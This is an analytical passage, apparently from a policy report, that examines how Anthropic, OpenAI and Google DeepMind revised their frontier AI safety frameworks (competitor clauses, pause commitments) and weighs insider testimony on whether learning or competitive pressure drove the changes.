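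Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had no competitor clause in its main text. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, included one. DeepMind described safety as a public good and said some safeguards would be much less valuable unless everyone used them. It also said its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This reservation applied to the entire framework and gave no criteria for when DeepMind could invoke it.

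Ten weeks later, OpenAI added a narrower clause in version 2 of its framework. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It could do this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove it.

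Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) removed the company's general reservation and made comparison with rivals part of its ordinary decisions. When DeepMind decides whether a model that has crossed a misuse threshold is safe to release, it may consider, among other factors, the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". A model's security can also count as adequate if it matches that of similar models elsewhere.

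OpenAI's version is an exception that it must announce, whereas DeepMind can apply its version in every model review without telling anyone. Zhu counts DeepMind's provision as a weakening and writes that version 2.0 had nothing like it. Version 2.0 did lack this test, but the older reservation was arguably broader.

Anthropic turned its own clause around in February 2026. The old footnote let the company drop below a strict standard if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0 and its successors, the company may proceed by default, and an appendix describes when it must be stricter. As Anthropic words the appendix in version 3.1, there are three such cases:

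- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as it takes to make a strong argument that the risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
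- One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

This list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in that case, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. It still listed the appendix in version 3.4.

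DeepMind kept its provision when it tightened other rules in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) even extends the comparison of security levels to the new Tracked Capability Levels. But DeepMind deleted "for example" from the sentence introducing its conditions for accepting a risk, so a model now has to meet the listed conditions.

Meta's unannounced edit of March 2025 excluded models that merely match the best existing ones from its framework. This isn't a competitor clause in the usual sense, because it changes the policy's scope and not its safeguards. But it can have a similar effect, since every advance by a rival raises the level at which Meta's rules begin to apply. The xAI changes that Zhu quotes include no clause about rivals, but they are only a small sample of xAI's commitments.

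### Promises to pause changed over the same period

Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. By February 2025, DeepMind wrote that its response "may involve" putting work on hold. In September 2025, it dropped that sentence from its description of how it responds to warnings.

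Anthropic had moved first. In October 2024 it replaced its original policy's general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and it let its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. Other promises to pause remained in the policy until version 3.0.

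OpenAI is the exception, because it kept a firm rule of the kind that DeepMind and Anthropic were loosening under the same competition. In April 2025, while adding its competitor clause, OpenAI still promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. None of its models had reached that level, so the promise didn't restrict its work at the time. Even so, competition alone evidently didn't determine how the developers worded their policies.

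### Competition, imitation or shared learning

The general direction of these changes is consistent with competitive pressure. Between October 2024 and September 2025, three companies racing to build the most capable models gave themselves more room to respond to rivals. Anthropic widened its trigger for such a response from a rogue state to any developer with weaker safeguards. OpenAI cited more frequent releases and a growing number of labs among its reasons for revising its framework.

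But Anthropic wrote its first clause before any rival had published a framework, so it did not wait for competition to start hurting it. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes the stronger claim that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. That describes the 2024 footnote well but the 2023 emergency clause only loosely, since an ordinary competitor with mediocre safeguards would not have triggered the emergency clause.

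OpenAI also attached more conditions to its clause than a company would need if it only wanted freedom. It promised to remain safer than the rival and to prove it, which limits what it can gain from invoking the clause. But a company gives up little by accepting such conditions until it wants to invoke the clause. DeepMind attached no similar conditions to its version, so pressure is a somewhat more plausible explanation for DeepMind's change.

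There is direct evidence of imitation, at least for parts of the frameworks other than the competitor clause. OpenAI writes in its footnotes that its Capability and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI credits nobody for the competitor clause, but the clause closely follows the structure of Anthropic's footnote from six months earlier. In both, if a rival crosses a threshold without comparable safeguards, the company may lower its own safeguards but must then be open about the risk or the adjustment.

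DeepMind's first clause resembles Anthropic's much less. Its argument about public goods, and its description of safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively", look more like what Anthropic published a year later, in version 3.0. Anthropic may have copied the idea from DeepMind, or the two may have reached it separately or through shared advisers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes safety frameworks as most useful for risks that AI makes worse than existing tools do. This compares AI with existing tools rather than with a rival's AI, but it shows that developers have a place to agree on common criteria.

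Timing is weak evidence of whether a developer copied a clause or adopted it after careful study. Shipan and Volden could expect imitation to happen quickly because a city can pass a law in any year. An AI developer that wants to copy a clause may wait until its next scheduled revision, so a gap of four or six months fits either explanation.

GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Four developers published new versions of their safety policies in the following five months. Meta and DeepMind published theirs within eight weeks and tightened more old commitments than they loosened, while xAI and Naver mostly loosened theirs. This doesn't suggest that developers rushed to follow Anthropic, although Meta and DeepMind had probably written most of their revisions before version 3.0 came out in February.

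Shared learning is a more plausible explanation if the clauses fit the collective action problem that the developers describe. The problem is real for some safeguards. If an equally capable model is available without protections, people who want to build a weapon can use that one, and a careful company prevents little by refusing them. The argument is much weaker for the danger that a company's own model will escape human control, because a rival's carelessness does not make that model safer.

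DeepMind's version 3.0 largely follows this distinction. It lists rivals' models as a factor in deciding whether to release a model that people might misuse, but not a model that can accelerate AI research. It compares DeepMind's security with rivals' in both cases, which also makes some sense, because a thief can target the company with the weakest security. In version 2.0, DeepMind likewise recommended its highest security level only for models that could fully automate AI research, and insisted that the whole field must adopt that level for them. If DeepMind had simply wanted fewer obligations, it would have had no reason to be so selective.

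OpenAI's clause covers all three of its tracked categories, including AI that improves itself. The requirement not to increase overall risk might prevent OpenAI from using the clause where the argument fails, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it met the requirement.

Imitation is therefore a good explanation for the form of OpenAI's clause, and learning for much of the detail in DeepMind's. Competition may also have played a part in both. A developer might drop a promise because it sincerely believes its restraint is useless while others carry on, or because it simply wants to keep up. Both motives depend on having competitors, and both would lead it to restore the promise once its rivals had made the same one. So watching whether developers tighten their rules together won't show which motive they had.

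A better test is a case where the safety argument for continuing disappears but the commercial one remains. Anthropic described such a case in its appendix, that of a company with a clear lead. The company could pause without letting a careless rival determine how fast the field moves, though it would lose sales and might lose the lead. If Anthropic had such a lead and delayed, that would be strong evidence that it meant the collective action argument. If it kept going, or kept finding that its lead was not quite clear enough, commercial pressure would become a much more likely explanation.

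The appendix may already apply. Version 3.1 defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met that threshold as a company, though it did not believe its newest model had. Whether the appendix applies depends on how Anthropic interprets that distinction and on how close it thinks its rivals are.

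## Weighing insider accounts and leaks

Staff, former staff and internal documents can sometimes show what the people who approved a revision were thinking, which policy texts and release dates can't. The table ranks kinds of insider evidence, strongest first, by how much they can usually show about the reasons for a decision.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
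| Documents written at the time | What people knew and argued before they had to defend the decision | Whoever leaks them chooses which ones to leak |
| Sworn testimony | What a witness will say when lying is a crime and an opponent asks the questions | Lawyers choose the subject, and memory fades |
| Named current staff | How the decision went, from people who still have access | They depend on the employer's goodwill |
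| Named former staff | Criticism that current staff may keep to themselves | They know little about events after they left, and may have a grievance or a new employer |
| Anonymous sources | Facts that nobody will give under their own name | Readers can't judge the source's position or motive |

The order is only a default, since an anonymous director who attended the meeting knows more than a named engineer who heard about it secondhand. Four questions help determine how much weight to give a particular statement.

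- Was the person in the room? In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave sworn evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever had written a long memo in 2023 making the case against the chief executive, Sam Altman, and acknowledged under questioning that much of it came from another executive, Mira Murati. An oath doesn't turn a second-hand story into a first-hand one.
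- What do they stand to gain? Besides money and a job, people may want to be proved right.
- Does the statement cut against that interest? People seldom invent facts that harm them, but an embarrassing admission may still help the speaker win some other argument.
- Is it independent of other accounts? Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, relied on two anonymous people for the fact that a new employee was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic, which had not announced the hiring, then confirmed it. After that, readers no longer had to trust the anonymous sources.

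### Holden Karnofsky's position

That new employee was Holden Karnofsky, who went on to lead the work on version 3.0, so few people could know more about how the revision came about. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released the new version, he published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay giving his own views rather than the company's, and then answered critics in the comments.

Few people have closer ties to Anthropic than Holden Karnofsky. According to Mathews and Goldman, he joined the company in January 2025 and reports to Jared Kaplan. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, and used to share a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. *Holden Karnofsky*, Harvard's profile of him as a university affiliate, describes designing the Responsible Scaling Policy as a focus of his job.

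Anthropic's October 2026 share filing lists Daniela Amodei as chair of the board, which approves changes to the policy. After the listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

The financial stake has grown quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion when Karnofsky joined, and State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that bankers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion by September 2026. Karnofsky has said that his wife pledged to give away 80% of her Anthropic shares, but the pledge isn't legally binding, and the remaining 20% could still be worth a great deal.

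Karnofsky has disclosed these ties elsewhere, but he doesn't mention the marriage or the shares in the essay. One commenter was astonished that others had replied with "walls of text" without mentioning the ties. They gave him reasons to present the revision favourably whatever its cause, though they don't make his account false.

He also had a reason not to criticise the old policy. He had helped METR develop and promote the idea behind it in 2023, so admitting that the design was flawed reflects badly on his own work.

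### What Karnofsky's account supports

Karnofsky calls the revision "first and foremost" a matter of learning from design flaws. Almost anyone who had led such a revision would say this whether or not it was true, so it is very weak evidence of why the policy changed. His more specific statements are more useful.

| Statement in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* | Points towards | Does it cut against Anthropic's interest? |
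|---|---|---|
| The old requirements came from abstract views of what would make risk low, not from what teams could achieve | Learning | Slightly |
| Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop sophisticated insiders | Learning | Yes |
| Leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, which the old policy would have answered with a pause or slowdown | Pressure | Yes |
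| There was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find models below the thresholds | Pressure | Yes, but it also helps to justify the revision |
| No leading company will pause or slow down much because of a policy like this | Pressure | Yes |
| The new commitments about competitors mostly signal intentions | Neither | Yes |

The passage about pressure has drawn the most attention. Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little benefit to the public. Staff therefore felt pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. In the comments, he added that he meant psychological pressure, like reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

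This admission is less damaging to Anthropic than it seems, because it is one of Karnofsky's main arguments for the change. If the threat of a pause distorts risk assessments, removing it should make them more honest. A commenter called aysja used the same admission to argue that Anthropic can't be trusted to govern itself, and that the company had responded by committing to even less. Either way, Karnofsky confirms that people inside the company expected the pause commitment to become burdensome soon.

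Karnofsky's comment on the competitor commitments is a clearer statement against interest. Kaplan had told reporters that Anthropic was committed to doing as well as its rivals or better if all of them were acting responsibly. Karnofsky wrote that both the upsides and downsides of this part of the policy were "pretty low", which weakens one of the company's public assurances without helping his own argument.

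On security, Karnofsky's account gives less support than his summary of it does to the idea that learning explains the policy change. He had doubted from the start that a company could protect its model weights from state attackers if powerful AI arrived soon, so he can't have learned later that the requirement was unrealistic. He supported it anyway, partly because he thought companies would object to anything unachievable and partly because he expected to "figure something out". He says he was surprised that people came to treat the policy as a set of hard promises that would be very difficult to revise. This lesson about how commitments work in public is closer to May's social learning than to a finding about security.

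The most useful fact in the essay may be that Karnofsky first pushed for the new approach in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic. The company did not switch on its ASL-3 safeguards until that May, and was still waiting to publish the results of its laboratory trial a year after he began. Neither experience can have prompted his proposal, though both may have helped him persuade others. He had been advising the company on the policy since about autumn 2024, so he could have drawn some lessons from that.

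The early date also makes it harder to attribute the idea to anything that happened in late 2025 or early 2026. Karnofsky says he had long been pessimistic about regulation by then. But the date doesn't rule out competition as a cause. Mathews and Goldman report that when he joined, Anthropic was under pressure to improve its models quickly. It had no reasoning model to match those of OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and was raising another $2 billion.

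Other insiders explain the revision differently. Anthropic's policy gives a collective action problem as the reason for the new approach, but Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He believes some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever the rival hoped they would do. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, emphasised politics instead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the company "misjudged what the environment would look like".

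Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that people give different accounts of what changed. He considers both his own and the company's honest, and they may well be. As with Larkfield's divided board, conflicting but honest accounts make a single motive less likely.

Karnofsky's testimony is also mainly about why he proposed the change, not why the board approved it. Mowshowitz, writing on 1 April 2026, has confirmation from an unnamed source that the board approved it only "very recently", so about a year passed between the proposal and the decision. Karnofsky describes a long and effortful process but doesn't say what persuaded the decision-makers. Minutes or emails from late 2025 would be better evidence of that than his essay.

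### What Anthropic staff had told people before

Much of the discussion below the essay was about whether Anthropic had led people to believe the old policy was binding. The answer bears on why Anthropic changed it. Revising the pause commitment after some experience would be unremarkable if everyone involved had always treated it as a first draft. But if staff had presented it as a fixed limit, removing it shortly before it was likely to apply looks more like giving in to pressure.

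Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Some said they aimed to withstand hackers working for states and were ready to pause if they couldn't. Habryka had direct knowledge of these conversations, but he also had something to gain, since he had predicted that Anthropic would drop its security commitments, and he wrote "I told you so". Still, he said that Karnofsky, unlike others at the company, had been clear and consistent about the policy, and Mowshowitz quotes Habryka as saying that abandoning it was right because it was unworkable. Someone building a one-sided case would probably have left out both concessions.

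Habryka also cited a 2023 online exchange from the time, in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

In 2026 Hubinger said he had meant only that the text stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka thought the critic had clearly been asking what the company would do in practice. He pointed out that he and Hubinger had also set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic would pause, with no exception for a change of policy. Two people who took part still disagree about what Hubinger meant, even though his words are on record.

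Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought this exchange was a poor example but expected that similar things had happened. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. Thomas replied after the accusations were public, so his account isn't fully independent of Habryka's. It is still the strongest testimony in the dispute, because a current employee admitted to conduct that embarrassed both himself and the company.

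Thomas also recalled that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that near-final drafts had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. He did not think there had been a moment when Anthropic decided that its commitments were no longer firm, because nobody had defined precisely how firm they were.

Karnofsky replied to the complaints about broken promises by asking for specifics. He thought there was probably some truth in them, but was surprised by how rarely anyone said who had promised what to whom. He couldn't recall encountering such promises himself. This is weak evidence that none were made, because he had been at Anthropic for only about a year and the disputed conversations mostly took place earlier.

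Older documents support Karnofsky's account of his own views. METR's 2023 introduction to scaling policies, which he quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggested that companies might write policies that let them continue if less careful developers did. A later paper by Karnofsky proposed similar "escape clauses", although it also described delaying development if safeguards weren't ready. The evidence is consistent with Karnofsky having always seen the policy as conditional while some of his future colleagues presented it as a firm promise.

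### Former OpenAI staff on shortened testing

Most insider testimony about OpenAI concerns its practices, and only some of it bears on why the company rewrote its framework in April 2025.

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on control of superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. In a public thread, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and promised that it would. Leike knew first-hand what resources his team had received, and he gave up a senior job. He also joined Anthropic the same month, which gave him an interest in his old employer's reputation, though that matters less given Altman's reply. But Leike was describing general priorities, 11 months before the revision.

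Testimony about testing times is more specific. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had felt pressed to rush GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date. One anonymous source complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. An anonymous member of the testing team said the tests took one week, which was enough, but agreed that the schedule had been squeezed. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Because the sources disagreed about whether the tests were adequate, their shared claim that the tests were rushed is easier to believe.

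After speaking to eight people familiar with the process, the Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months in the past. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler questioned whether OpenAI was keeping its promise to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models.

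Four days later OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, which narrowed that promise. This order of events suggests that the company may have been changing its rules to match what it already did. It doesn't show why the practice had changed. Staff could have found fine-tuned testing uninformative, or they could have run out of time before launches. The eight sources could say whether time was short, but testers outside the company's leadership would not necessarily know why the company rewrote a particular clause.

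### Resignations in 2026

A resignation at about the time of a policy change is not necessarily evidence about that change. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, the month version 3.0 of the policy came out, with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma also wrote of constant pressure within the organisation to set aside what matters most. Staff had been able to read drafts of the new policy for months, so it may have contributed to the resignation. But Sharma did not name the policy, and people leave jobs for many reasons.

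Jacob Coxon gave a fuller explanation when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to State of AI, he wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. His account supports the general claim that competition affects safety work at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about version 3.0 because he worked on training models, joined only in 2026 and didn't cite a policy change as his reason for leaving.

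Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from current models was low, which most headlines left out. He still worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, so he was speaking against an obvious financial interest. But like Coxon, he was giving his view of the danger, which doesn't explain a decision others had made seven months earlier.

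### Who speaks and who stays silent

Outsiders hear only from insiders who are willing and able to talk. Suppose 100 people at Larkfield have inside knowledge of the company's decision to delete its security promise. Eighty think the mock attacks were the main reason, and 20 think it was the launch date. If ten of the 20 speak publicly but only four of the 80 do, most of the accounts outsiders hear will blame the launch. If a contract bars the 20 from speaking, outsiders will hear only the four accounts favourable to the company, even though staff opinion is the same.

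In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the equity provision. The company said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the agreements. That July an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that his company had also put non-disparagement terms into some severance agreements and was removing them.

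Outsiders can therefore infer very little from an absence of criticism by people who left OpenAI before mid-2024. A person who speaks despite such a penalty deserves more weight, at least as evidence of sincerity. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he knew why executives had made a particular decision.

Current employees are also limited in what they can say. When another critic asked whether Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to recruit staff and attract investors, Thomas agreed that they had played some part in recruitment but declined to discuss internal fundraising. Most employees would decline to discuss fundraising whatever the answer was, so his refusal is hardly evidence either way. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but it might not cover an employee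 who revealed only that a lawful revision had a commercial motive.

The people who do speak are also unrepresentative. The discussion below Karnofsky's essay was on a forum whose users worry more than most people about catastrophic risk from AI. Anthropic researchers who share that worry defended the decision or expressed regret about it. Sales staff, lawyers and investors, who might have been better placed to describe commercial pressure, were largely absent.

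Hindsight affects both sides. Critics of Anthropic remember predicting that it would abandon its commitments, and may forget predictions that failed. Karnofsky describes flaws in the old policy after two years of watching it operate, and may overestimate how clearly he saw them at the time. Dated records help correct this. The 2023 texts show that escape clauses existed from the start, and an early draft of version 3.0 would show which of his reasons Karnofsky was already giving in February 2025.

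Written predictions can also make departures easier to interpret. One Anthropic employee has published a partial list of things that would lead them to resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy and misleading the public about it. If that person left after a revision, outsiders could ask whether one of those things had happened. If they stayed, that would suggest at least one insider did not consider the revision deceptive. But amending the policy through the proper process would not violate it, so they could stay even if they thought competition was the reason for the change.

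## Separating learning from pressure when both are present

In one essay, Karnofsky described flaws in Anthropic's old policy and the pressure it put on staff, and he may be right about both. An outsider has to work out how much each contributed to the revision, which is harder than finding out whether each existed.

### Why learning and pressure arrive together

As AI models become more capable, developers learn more about their safety rules and also give up more by following them. While models are weak, developers can't try out a rule about dangerous ones, and they give up nothing by following it. Once a model nears the rule's threshold, staff discover whether the tests work and whether anyone can build the safeguards, while the company starts to face delays and lost sales. Capability is therefore a confounder, a shared cause of both the new evidence and the commercial pressure, so a revision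 that follows both could be due to either.

There are at least four paths from a more capable model to a looser rule:

- Staff test the model, find that the rule is faulty and change it. This is learning.
- The rule starts to delay a valuable product, so the company changes it. This is pressure.
- The delay leads executives to order a review of the rule. The review finds a real fault, and the company changes the rule because of it.
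- The company tries to follow the rule and finds that it costs far more than expected.

When a delay prompts the review, pressure determines which lessons the company learns. Suppose five of Larkfield's rules are too strict and five are too weak, but executives order reviews only of the rules that hold up launches. Every review is honest and good evidence supports every change, yet the framework only gets looser because nobody studied the weak rules. An outsider who checked each change separately would conclude that Larkfield had learned, and would miss the pressure. It therefore helps to ask which rules a company chose to review, as well as what the reviews found.

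A company that discovers a rule is burdensome has also learned something, but not necessarily about safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky partly rejects this distinction between burden and safety. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and says this isn't because he values business goals for their own sake. He thinks a burdensome rule with a small benefit takes safety staff away from better work, tempts people to follow its letter instead of its spirit, and turns others against safety policies in general.

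That view is reasonable, but it lets a company describe almost any burdensome rule as a safety mistake. One way to limit this is to ask what kind of harm the company says the rule caused. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's effort to protect its model weights, partly by limiting how much data can leave its systems, led it to neglect many small, dull security improvements. That neglect harms safety directly. Lost sales harm safety only if one also accepts that the world is safer when Anthropic is richer.

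### Looking for clauses where evidence and cost differ

An outsider can partly separate learning from pressure by finding rules that were faulty but easy to comply with, or sound but burdensome. Suppose Larkfield's framework has 40 clauses, and an outsider has judged how sound and how burdensome each one is.

| Kind of clause | Number | Loosened | Share loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty and expensive | 12 | 9 | 75% |
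| Faulty but cheap | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Sound but expensive | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Sound and cheap | 22 | 2 | 9% |

Larkfield loosened 10 of its 15 faulty clauses (67%) but only 4 of its 25 sound ones (16%), which looks like learning. It also loosened 11 of its 15 expensive clauses (73%) but only 3 of its 25 cheap ones (12%), which looks like pressure.

Comparing clauses that differ in either fault or cost, but not both, gives a better idea of why Larkfield loosened them. Among the expensive clauses, it loosened 75% of the faulty ones and 67% of the sound ones, so a fault made little difference. Among the faulty clauses, it loosened 75% of the expensive ones and 33% of the cheap ones, so cost made a large difference. Pressure therefore seems the better explanation.

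But this conclusion depends on only six clauses. If Larkfield had loosened one more of the clauses that were faulty but easy to follow, and one fewer of those that were sound but burdensome, the same comparisons would favour learning. Real frameworks are likely to have few such clauses too, because most of the rules that models are now testing have begun to burden developers.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

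Because so few clauses are informative, an outsider has to ask whether the company would have made the change under different conditions. This test can mislead if learning and pressure would each have been enough alone. Larkfield's divided board needed both the mock attacks and the launch date to delete its security promise, but a different board might have deleted it for either reason. Removing one reason would then change nothing, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

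The two boards look the same from outside because both reasons were present for each, and each dropped its promise. They differ only in what they would have done if one reason had been missing. We can ask four questions of this kind about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

#### Would Anthropic have made the change if its rivals had kept equal rules?

Anthropic would probably have kept some form of the pause commitment if it could have been sure that other developers would behave similarly. Karnofsky writes that slowing down might have been a good idea in that case, though he doesn't think this was plausible.

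His other complaints don't depend on rivals. Without rivals, staff would still have disagreed about what ASL-3 security required, and the goals for the next level would still have been too abstract to plan around. So Anthropic would probably have rewritten its lists of safeguards and published a roadmap of achievable goals anyway. It dropped the pause because of rivals, but much of the rest of the revision was a response to design flaws.

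Rivals had some comparable written rules. OpenAI's framework still contained its promise to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities, so Anthropic's argument depended on expecting rivals not to keep such promises. Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly because of this kind of policy.

OpenAI partly tested that prediction six months later, when it paused parts of its development over safety. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it had never done so before, and its policy had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. But the main pause lasted two weeks and followed a security breach, so the policy was not the only cause. The prediction still holds if "significantly" means months, though it looks a little less certain than it did in February.

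This question separates design flaws from concern about rivals, but it can't show whether that concern was about safety or sales.

#### Did the lesson also allow a stricter revision?

If Anthropic had learned only that some of its promises were unachievable, it could have replaced them with achievable ones that still bound it. GovAI suggested two that Anthropic left out. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for the safety goals in its roadmap. It could also have required its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. GovAI thought such commitments would burden Anthropic relatively little, and neither depends on what rivals do.

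GovAI made a similar point about outside reviewers. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations could review its risk reports more broadly. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations, for example by promising to work with them, which would show demand.

Anthropic had safety reasons to be cautious about some of this. A fixed budget might tie money to a goal that turns out to matter less than expected. Karnofsky also explains that an outside reviewer could criticise the company unfairly based on secrets that it couldn't discuss in public. But he admits that Anthropic should ideally have required outside review at a lower capability level, and that it set the level so high partly because it lacked time. He gives no comparable argument against board approval, which the new policy already requires for some decisions.

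Anthropic could also have kept more of the old policy while adding new parts. Karnofsky says the roadmap was incompatible with the old approach because teams would have had two conflicting plans. He sees less conflict between the old approach and the risk reports, although he thinks the threat of a pause would have distorted them. He concedes that drafting the new policy but holding it back until Anthropic needed its escape clause would not "obviously" have been wrong.

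One of Karnofsky's reasons against waiting is that a last-minute change would set a worse example, and that the last minute might come "relatively soon". That is a good reason to act early, but it applies only because the old promise was about to become difficult to keep. The lesson about design is hard to separate from that approaching difficulty, even in his own argument.

The missing commitments suggest that Anthropic drew a broader lesson than the flaws required. They aren't strong evidence of competitive pressure, because a company worried only about its rivals could easily have added them and used them to defend the revision. Karnofsky writes that he now generally prefers fewer commitments and more flexibility. He could have learned that from two years with a rigid policy, but a company that expects its promises to become a burden will tend to want the same thing.

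#### Will Anthropic raise its safeguards again if rivals match them?

Anthropic has promised to adopt strong protections if every serious rival does. Breaking that promise would reveal more about its motives than keeping it. If Anthropic still held back after its rivals had adopted strong protections, concern about careless rivals could not have been its real reason for holding back. If it did follow them, either a safety motive or a commercial one could explain the decision.

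Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard, where the cost is similar, is easier to check. In August 2026 OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its models during training and testing, and estimated that the system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. An outsider can therefore ask whether Anthropic already had equally good monitoring, adopted it afterwards, or had a reason not to.

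#### Was the reason on record before the pressure began?

Whether learning can be separated from pressure depends on the particular reason and the particular pressure. The escape clause in METR's 2023 post, which permits a company to continue, is older than the pressure. This shows that Anthropic did not invent the argument about rivals to save a particular launch. But the post also recommended that a company using this exception admit to its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now says he would tone down that language, and the milder conditions attached to the exception do not predate the pressure.

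The claim that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's risk assessments can't pass this test even if it is true, because nobody could have observed the distortion until a pause became likely. People can learn about the effects of pressure only after it begins, so an outsider shouldn't count the lateness of such a lesson against it.

### The Pentagon dispute of February 2026

Anthropic released version 3.0 in the same week that its dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and fire on targets without human control.

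- 9 January: Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI.
- 24 February: Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the end of that week to agree. Anthropic released version 3.0 the same day.
- 26 February: Amodei publicly refused.
- 27 February: President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

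Anthropic denied that the revision was related to the dispute. The denial is weak evidence compared with the rest of the record, because the company would have said the same if there had been a link.

The order of events shows that the dispute did not produce the new policy. Karnofsky had been working on the policy for a year, and near-final drafts had circulated inside Anthropic for months. He had also shown people previews and collected their questions before publication.

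The dispute and version 3.0 also concerned different issues. Hegseth objected to limits on how the military could use Claude, whereas version 3.0 concerns when a model becomes too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. Dropping the pause commitment met none of the Pentagon's demands, and two days later Anthropic refused those demands at great risk to its government business. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises with version 3.0, credits the company with standing up for its beliefs in the dispute.

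The coincidence is less surprising than it looks. Suppose Anthropic could have released the policy in any of 26 weeks, and critics would have found six of them suspicious because of a funding round, a product launch or a political fight. An unrelated release would have fallen in a suspicious week 23% of the time. If a company trying to please the government would have chosen such a week 60% of the time, the timing is about 2.6 times as likely under that explanation as under coincidence.

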